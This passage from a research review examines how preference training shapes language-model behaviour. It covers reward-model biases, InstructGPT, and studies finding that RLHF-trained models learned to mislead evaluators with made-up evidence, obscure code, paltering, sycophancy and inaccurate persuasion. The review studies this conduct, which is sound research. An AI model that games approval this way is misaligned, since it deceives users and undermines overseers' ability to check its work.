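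The researchers made 100 pairs of answers for each of five cues and took the majority vote of three people on each pair. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same answers. On average, the models' rankings differed from the human majority's choice on 39.4% of the pairs. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, 40.6% for flattery and 12.6% for list formatting.

| Cue | What the altered answer looks like | Change in disagreement after retraining |
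|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Many general claims in place of a few specific ones | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | Technical terms in place of ordinary words | −17.1 points |
| Length | Wordier, with little new information | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | Praises the question and echoes the user's framing | +3.8 points |
| Structure | A list in place of prose | +4.7 points |

The low disagreement rate for lists is less impressive than it looks, because people and reward models both chose the list about nine times in ten, and two judges who did so at random would disagree on only 18% of pairs. For flattery, people chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often. Two judges choosing evenly at random would disagree on 50% of pairs, so the reward models, which disagreed with people on 40.6%, were not much better than chance at predicting which flattering answers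 people would like. Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human votes, since three people is a small sample and the paper calls the annotations somewhat noisy.

Commercial language models acting as judges showed a clearer bias towards flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time. Developers who rely on AI feedback could therefore reward flattery more than human raters would.

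Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the reward models' preferences to their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the constructed pairs, the cues had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Jargon, for example, probably accompanies some expertise in ordinary data, but in the constructed pairs it came without any. People liked it less there, while the reward models still rewarded it.

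To correct this, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had a given cue and had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, which stayed labelled as rejected. Further training on these examples reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also reduced the average gap between how often people and reward models chose the altered answer, from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, almost did not change.

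A plausible explanation for the slight deterioration on lists and flattery is that the new examples contain the cue only in rejected answers, so a reward model can learn that the cue is bad in itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise attribute the deterioration to overcorrection, because the reward models had not been favouring lists or flattery more than people did. With 100 pairs per cue, changes of four or five points could also be partly chance.

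### How a slight preference for length grows

Length bias starts with a small imbalance in the comparisons. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that raters chose the longer answer in 58% of their test pairs from the HH data. So a reward model that always picked the longer answer would be right on 58% of these pairs.

The reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality because length is easier to detect. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found correlations between length and reward of 0.72 on WebGPT (questions with human ratings), 0.55 on Stack (technical questions with upvotes) and 0.67 on RLCD (dialogues with synthetic preferences).

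When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing leaves fewer comparisons to learn from, which may explain part of the fall, but the original reward model still seems to have learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so balancing the data does not always remove the reward model's length bias.

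Finally, the assistant learns to write longer answers. Suppose half of a starting model's answers to a prompt are long, and long answers have a 58% win rate, which implies a reward advantage of 0.32. The optimal policy with β = 5 then produces long answers 83% of the time. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, PPO increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

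Researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training to find out how much of the increase in reward came from length. On the WebGPT dataset, improvements among answers of similar length accounted for only 2% of the gain, and the rest came from writing longer answers. Such improvements accounted for 27% of the gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

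Singhal and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. On WebGPT, language models simulating human judges preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the ordinary reward model. Results on the other two datasets were just as close. The judges may have had a length bias of their own, but this can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model produced even longer answers, but these won only 48% of the time.

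They hypothesise that the KL penalty ruled out simple ways of adding length, such as repetition, and that the easiest remaining way was to be more descriptive. If so, pressure towards length accidentally produced some real improvement.

Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises steeply with length among short answers, levels off among longer ones and sometimes dips slightly among the longest. A penalty that subtracts the same amount for every extra word would therefore correct too little for length among short answers and too much among long ones.

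Layout also affects which answers raters prefer. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) lists clear, distinct sections among the strongest positive predictors of preference in HH-RLHF. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues analysed preferences in more detail, using an algorithm to find the relevant features instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the difference between two answers with a few features from a larger set, here about four of 32. A language model then put each feature into words, and a regression estimated its effect on raters' choices with length held constant. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, so the preference for formatting isn't just a preference for length.

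### Confidence and perceived accuracy

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked whether a confident tone makes an answer seem more accurate. They gave several models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious when writing summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the errors they noticed, and the researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves for each type of error.

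Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew the hypothesis and concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased, but these mistakes are what we would expect if crowdworkers judged accuracy by tone.

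General impressions also affected judgements of accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can be true and their instructions were to judge facts in absolute terms.

In a separate experiment, one group marked errors in answers while another gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and the people marking errors agreed less about which answers contained them than about any other type of error.

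Later datasets show the same preference for confidence. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and found that users tended to vote for answers that made more confident statements and against answers that acknowledged limitations or uncertainty. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize justified doubt along with evasion, which would harm calibration. However, raters in PRISM, a dataset about controversial topics, disliked definitive opinions, though they disliked a refusal to express any opinion even more.

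### Cues as evidence of quality

Raters may have sensible reasons for these preferences. A long answer has room for more information, headings help readers find what they need, and people who know a subject often sound confident. Even the crowdworkers who overlooked errors in Hosking and colleagues' study would have had some reason to trust complex language, because the more complex answers contained fewer factual errors.

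Raters also reward correctness. In the Arena data, Findeis and colleagues measured how strongly each trait predicted the votes on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Factual correctness scored 0.11, about the same as confidence (0.10) and somewhat less than formatting (0.17) or length (0.16). Each score multiplies how often the answers in a pair differ in a trait by how well the trait predicts the vote when they do. Almost any two answers differ in length, but many are equally accurate, which lowers the score for correctness. If answers differed noticeably in accuracy in only 30% of pairs, for example, a score of 0.11 would mean that the more accurate answer won 68% of those pairs.

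This comparison is uncertain for two reasons. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged factual correctness, and it may rate answers as more accurate when they sound confident. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate the choices there. Their results therefore exaggerate the role of style in preference data as a whole.

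Favouring a cue is most clearly a bias when people reject that cue in isolation. In the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people rejected jargon and vagueness but chose lists about 90% of the time, even when the list contained the same information as the prose. A reward model that favours lists therefore matches human preferences, at least on these prompts.

### Attention, expertise and taste

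A rater might prefer the uncritical review of the library essay because they skimmed both reviews and that one read better. Or they might have read both carefully but not understood why a fall in crime after the library opened proves little. Or they might have understood this and felt that a proud author deserved encouragement. The three cases call for different remedies. More time or better pay might reduce skimming, while a lack of knowledge calls for expert raters or help checking claims. The third rater has made no mistake, but a developer may still want raters to apply a different standard.

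Lack of expertise seems to explain only part of the preference for surface features. In the MultiPref dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 conversations. On Findeis and colleagues' scale, the preference for longer answers was 0.30–0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for the AI judge. The preference for formatting followed the same order. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler heuristics. But the gap between experts and non-experts is small compared with the preference they share, so replacing crowdworkers with experts would leave most of the preference for length in place.

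In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers did worse on misconceptions that were harder to recognize, which also points to limited expertise. However, they had no internet access, so even a diligent rater could not have looked anything up. Inattention better explains why raters in Hosking and colleagues' study judged irrelevant answers less factual. They had apparently formed an overall impression and based their judgments of the details on it.

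Taste is easiest to recognize when people consistently disagree with each other. Movva and colleagues could estimate individual preferences in Community Alignment, one of the datasets they analysed, because it identifies its raters. Raters generally preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, a disagreement that training the raters would not and should not remove.

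Preferences also differ between groups of raters. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance emphasizing harms and negative consequences helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment, where an optimistic framing without criticism added 12 points. The critical review of the library essay might therefore do better with a reward model trained on Reddit votes than with one trained on Community Alignment, although neither group was rating essays. Developers often mix such datasets, and the resulting reward model may reflect a compromise that no group of raters would endorse.

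### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Evidence about raters can show that a training signal contains a bias, and under some assumptions a theorem links that bias to the direction in which weak training will push an assistant. The evidence can't show what the assistant will learn, partly because a feature can predict raters' choices without causing them. Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasizing sustainability lost 34 percentage points in Community Alignment, even though most of the raters were politically in the centre or on the left. The likely reason is that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Because the comparisons are consistent with either lesson, a reward model might learn to penalize irrelevance, or it might learn to penalize sustainability, even in answers to questions about recycling.

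The outcome also depends on how developers use the reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the Claude 2 reward model, measuring, among other things, how often an assistant repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. These repetitions became less frequent with best-of-N selection from an earlier Claude model's answers, but more frequent during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The starting models and prompts also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But no one could have predicted these opposite results by examining only the reward model.

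Some of an assistant's behaviour also predates preference training. Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) later found two forms of sycophancy that originate at different points in training, a difference that no analysis of preference data could have revealed.

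## Training experiments: what improves and what only looks better

The most direct way to find out what an assistant learns from approval is to train one and then test it. The test needs a standard other than approval, since a model that has learned only to please raters will also get better ratings. For the library essay, researchers would have to check whether the review points out the missing comparison with other towns, as well as whether people like it.

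Most experiments only partly meet this condition. InstructGPT, the earliest large one, relied mainly on labelers' preferences but also included some tests with checkable answers.

### What InstructGPT gained

OpenAI made three sizes of InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model. Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion. For the largest version, reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

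The small model almost certainly knew less than the large one, but it had the advantage of treating a prompt as a request. Ouyang and colleagues found that the largest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the lead falls from 1.7 points to 0.9, so better prompting closed about half the gap without any training.

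The comparison with GPT-3 also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). InstructGPT's win rate against a model trained only with SFT was 73%, which comes closer to isolating what approval-based training added. This lead is slightly bigger than its lead over GPT-3 with worked examples, even though labelers generally ranked the SFT model above that version of GPT-3, so the preferences don't quite fit the Bradley-Terry model. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so it had not merely learned the tastes of particular people. It could still have learned tastes that most raters share, such as a preference for longer answers.

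Some of the gains were in accuracy. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Labelers made these judgments too, but they could check each answer against the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, according to the paper's introduction. But the results section describes the improvement as small but significant, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

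The toxicity tests suggest that InstructGPT mainly improved at following instructions. When both models were told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when both were told to be toxic, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic.

InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions transferred to tasks that were very rare in the training data. When a French prompt asked for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked the purpose of a list in some code, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often the behaviour occurred, but they note that GPT-3 answered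 the code question roughly half the time and that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

The examples nevertheless show that InstructGPT had learned to do what the prompt asks. It did so even when the language changed, and a habit tied to the wording of English instructions would not have carried over. Its ability to write in French or read code must have come mostly from pretraining.

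Other habits were more like rules of thumb. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT listed several theories without questioning the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. OpenAI had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the researchers think the reward model learned to reward hedging. A calibrated model would hedge only on hard questions.

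Training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, although the model still did worse than GPT-3 on reading and translation. A stronger KL penalty was less effective, because it reduced the reward a lot and never fully restored the scores. We can't tell from these scores whether the abilities had weakened or whether the model's new habits interfered with them.

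### Transfer and variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied transfer more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained models to summarize texts or follow instructions, then tested them on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model trained to summarize Reddit posts had to summarize news articles. RLHF generalized better than SFT, especially when the new inputs differed a lot from the training data, but it made the answers much less varied. Because a language model judged which answers were better, the experiment shows that the ability to win approval generalizes, but not whether correctness does.

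A more recent theoretical result has the same limitation. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the training data cover well enough. They then prove that the generalization error is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. But this error is measured in reward. If the reward model scores long answers higher, more data makes it more certain that the assistant will also earn a high reward on new prompts, whether or not its answers are good.

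The formula for the optimal policy explains why variety falls. Suppose the starting model opens its reviews of the library essay in ten equally common ways, and one of them earns 0.2 more reward than the rest. At β = 5 its share rises from 10% to 23%, and at β = 20 it rises to 86%. A small, consistent preference can nearly eliminate nine acceptable alternatives. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). Mode collapse means that a model produces only a few of the kinds of output it could produce. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes a related loss, in which models fall back on default answers and become harder to steer towards other perspectives with a prompt.

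How much this matters depends on the task. Someone who wants twenty ideas for a novel loses a lot if they all sound alike. On a factual question, favoring the most likely answer can help. Suppose a model gives one date for a battle 70% of the time and another date 30% of the time, and these percentages match each date's actual chance of being correct. Its answers are correct 58% of the time on average. If training makes it give the more likely date 95% of the time, its accuracy rises to 68% without it having learned any more history.

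The same training can improve a model's accuracy and damage its calibration. For example, a trained model may assign 95% to an answer that has only a 70% chance of being right. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, says that base models often have well-calibrated probabilities, and that RLHF can destroy this calibration by skewing the probabilities towards the likelier answers.

### Whether approval teaches more than style

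*LIMA* supported the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that later training mainly teaches format. It fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. People judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The argument is that if 1,000 examples are nearly enough, there can't be much left to learn.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it also depends on raters' approval. Raters who respond mostly to format will approve of a model that has learned only format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra et al., 2024) tested the hypothesis on benchmarks with known answers. A handful of examples was enough to teach models the right style, but their performance in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept improving as the number of examples grew. The paper used supervised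 fine-tuning, so it shows that post-training can teach more than style, but not that training on approval does.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert accepts that much of what RLHF changes is style but objects to calling it "just" style. He argues that style is intertwined with information, so retelling known material well can produce a new bestseller. He adds that users benefit from a model that is more succinct or more fun to use, and he credits the success of Meta's Llama 3 on Arena to its personality.

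Lambert illustrates the effect with explanations of RLHF from two versions of Tülu 3, one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only and the other with DPO as well. The DPO answer is longer and uses numbered lists and bold headings. It also explains the central idea, that the method compares pairs of actions and infers a reward function from people's choices. The SFT answer only mentions "preferences between actions" in a list of types of feedback. Lambert considers the information in the two answers similar, but here the pressure for a longer, more structured answer seems to have produced a better explanation, along with a fairly generic list of challenges.

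Lambert is much less positive about training that goes too far in this direction. Many developers have used preference training to raise scores on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges simple conversations, without improving proportionally on evaluations that are harder to game. One 2024 paper reported that a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but Lambert says such claims do not hold up in real use. Alibaba's developers wrote that DPO improved an early Qwen model's human preference scores but made its benchmark results worse. The developers of Olmo 3, a later open model, chose a version with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over the versions that AI judges rated highest for chat.

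Style can therefore be part of a skill, particularly in explanation and tact, where an answer that nobody can follow has partly failed. But the Qwen example shows that approval and ability can move in opposite directions in the same model. Arena, which Lambert treats as the more demanding test, doesn't separate the two, because it counts users' votes and so also measures approval.

### Answers that persuade without being right

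In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval separately from correctness. They chose two kinds of task with known right answers, had people judge a model's work before and after training, and compared those judgments with the right answers.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model, Llama 2 7B, had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. They first trained it to imitate example arguments and then trained it with PPO, using a different reward model in each of two runs. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

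For programming, the researchers used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the training instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 between different evaluators. It approximates human approval well, but it is technically a weak verifiable reward.

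The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. They could consult the passage or run the program, earned more for correct judgments, and did not know which model had produced an answer. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed candidates who tended to agree blindly with the model. But most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read such a passage, so three minutes was far too short.

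| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three experiments. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

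We can also work out from the first two rows how people treated correct answers. Accepting any answer raises approval, but accepting a wrong one raises error and accepting a right one lowers it. If the share of right answers stays the same, any difference between the change in approval and the change in error must come from a change in how many right answers people accepted. In programming, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so the whole gain in approval came from wrong programs. In the first experiment on questions, error rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0, so people must have accepted fewer right answers and many more wrong ones.

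Wen and colleagues examined how the trained models persuaded people. In question answering, both the original and the trained model made up evidence. The original's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator agreed with its wrong answer about academic publishing and cited the statistics it gave as the reason.

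In programming, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators could not easily follow it, so they relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the APPS tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

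Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Nor was the increase in errors limited to a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment.

As a control, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for answering questions correctly or passing all the unit tests. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than before. The programmers' confidence also became better calibrated. In question answering, people were often unsure because this reward did not improve the models' arguments. Correct answers therefore got less credit than they deserved, which is a practical reason to train for good explanations as well as right answers.

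### What survives of the result

Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the code and disagreed. In the question-answering experiments, the reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which, according to GPT-4o, was too little to determine the right answer in 86–88% of cases. Such a model has little chance to become more accurate, but it can learn to argue better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

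They then repeated the experiment with the Arena reward, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, since real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of many raters, but the original paper did not mention the missing passages, and readers would not expect a standard pipeline to train a model without giving it the evidence.

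The critique has its own weaknesses. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in this experiment entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, reward hacking did not return by their definition, which requires accuracy to fall while reward rises. Accuracy stayed close to chance. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore explain part of the difference. They also did not repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know whether people would have found their model's remaining errors more convincing than before.

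The evidence from the programming experiment is stronger. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But most of the descriptions were complete, and the control with all the unit tests shows that the model could improve. Nobody has rerun this experiment without the limits.

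So the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models still stands. But the question-answering experiments do not show that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Together with the replication, they suggest that training on approval mainly makes models more persuasive when the relevant evidence is unavailable, and can make them more accurate when it is available. Real training probably includes both situations. A labeler who compares reviews of the library essay can check whether a review describes the essay's argument correctly, but probably doesn't know what happened to crime in other towns.

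### Indifference to truth

An answer can mislead without containing a false statement. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, studies this under a term that philosophers use for speech that disregards the truth. The paper distinguishes four forms, each of which could turn up in a review of the library essay:

- Empty rhetoric sounds good and says little ("a powerful testament to the role of libraries").
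- Paltering uses true statements to create a false impression, for instance by stressing that crime fell after the library opened and leaving out that it may have fallen everywhere.
- Weasel words avoid commitment ("many experts would suggest").
- Unverified claims assert something without support ("libraries are known to keep teenagers out of trouble").

Liang and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF on three benchmarks. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating of 5, an increase of 48% over the baseline. All four forms of bullshit became much more frequent on Marketplace, a benchmark about shopping advice.

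The experiment fits Wen and colleagues' findings in a setting closer to everyday use, where users want a recommendation and can't immediately check it. It also extends them by counting paltering and empty rhetoric, most of which an evaluator looking only for false statements would miss. But these counts describe only the text of the answers, so they don't show whether a model that makes an unverified claim has evidence against it or no information either way.

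### Training for persuasion or warmth

Other researchers have trained models directly for qualities that tend to win approval, which helps show what an assistant might give up to get them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) did this for persuasion. Its experiments included almost 77,000 people, 19 language models and more than 700 political issues. The researchers measured how much a conversation changed people's opinions, and separately checked the accuracy of over 460,000 claims the models made.

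Training models for persuasion increased their effect on opinions by up to 51%, and changing the prompt increased it by up to 27%. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. When these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate. The training had models imitate persuasive conversations and used a reward model to choose the most promising of several candidate replies, without reinforcement learning of the model itself. It also aimed to change opinions, which differs from winning approval, because people can enjoy a conversation without being persuaded.

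These results show that an assistant can be persuasive without being accurate, even when it persuades with factual claims. A conversation packed with claims gives the user many apparent reasons to change their mind, but the user can check only a few. If an assistant earned approval by seeming well informed, training on that approval would similarly encourage it to add claims it could not support.

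In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to give warmer answers and tested them on factual questions, medical advice and conspiracy theories. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

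Models trained in the same way to sound cold did not become less accurate overall, so further training alone does not explain the errors. This is the best evidence so far that tact and accuracy conflict in current models. They don't have to conflict in principle, but the models seem to have learned from warm examples to avoid unwelcome facts as well as harsh wording.

The warmth study used only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show that training on approval causes the same loss. It does make such a loss plausible, because raters often like supportive answers. Reinforcement learning could do better than imitation here if raters also penalized the errors, or worse if the errors were hard to notice.

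### Results by competence

No experiment of this kind has tested moral judgement as a whole. The closest evidence is about bias, and approval-based training did not reduce it much. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. *Aligning to What?* applied three preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B and tested the resulting models for overt and covert bias against African Americans. To detect covert bias, it used matched-guise probing, in which a model judges speakers who express the same content in different dialects. In most cases, training made both kinds of bias worse or left them about the same. Avoiding bias is only a small part of good moral judgement, and training that rewards general helpfulness may include few examples that involve bias.

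The table covers the main findings. "RL" means that the model itself learned by reinforcement learning.

| Competence | Result | Study | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Improved, with some transfer to other languages and code | Ouyang and colleagues | SFT, then RL |
| Factual accuracy, source text in the prompt | Improved over the base model | Ouyang and colleagues | SFT, then RL |
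| Answering questions about a passage, evidence missing in training | Only more convincing | Wen and colleagues | RL |
| Answering questions about a passage, full text in training | Improved | Chandna and colleagues | RL |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | Only more convincing | Wen and colleagues | RL, with a proxy for approval |
| Programming, reward from all tests | Improved | Wen and colleagues | RL, with a verifiable reward |
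| Reading comprehension and translation benchmarks | Worsened, then partly recovered | Ouyang and colleagues | SFT, then RL |
| Calibrated confidence | Often worsened, with too much hedging on some easy questions | *RLHF Deciphered*; Ouyang and colleagues | RL |
| Honest advice to shoppers | Worsened, while satisfaction rose | *Machine Bullshit* | RLHF |
| Persuasion | Improved, often at the expense of accuracy | Hackenburg and colleagues | SFT and selection by a reward model |
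| Conversational tact | Warmer, but less reliable | Ibrahim and colleagues | SFT |
| Moral judgement (bias only) | Mostly unchanged or worse | *Aligning to What?* | Preference training, partly RL |
| Variety of answers | Worsened | Kirk and colleagues | RL, compared with SFT |

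## The same models compared before and after each training stage

A finished assistant has been through pretraining, SFT and usually training on several kinds of reward, so a flaw in its behaviour could have come from any of these stages. Some developers of open models publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same test and see when a behaviour appears. They have mostly used this method to study sycophancy, whose origin was already in dispute.

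Yao and colleagues summarize the early results. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions a user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. Only later models, trained to follow instructions, clearly agreed with the user. Wei and colleagues (2023) did find sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models with at least 62 billion parameters, and training on instructions made it stronger.

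### Sycophancy by stage in three open pipelines

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkpoints of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 use DPO for preference training and then add a stage with verifiable rewards. SmolLM3 uses APO, a related method, and its developers merge the result with another version of the model.

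The researchers used three existing benchmarks. In SycEval, a rebuttal test, the model answers questions about mathematics and medicine and, whenever it is right, receives a rebuttal arguing for a wrong answer. The score is the share of these rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, users describe their background and beliefs and then ask the model which of two positions it supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views, and 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT, an advice test, measures how often replies to personal problems validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing of the situation.

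| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
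| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Across all nine, scores rose by an average of only 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

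The 92% ratio understates the role of preference training because, on the opinion test, it counts the neutral score of 50% as sycophancy. Tülu 3's score rose from 72% in the base model to 92% after preference training, and DPO contributed 7 of those 20 points. SFT also left some models little room for a further rise. SmolLM3, for example, already sided with the user 92% of the time before preference training.

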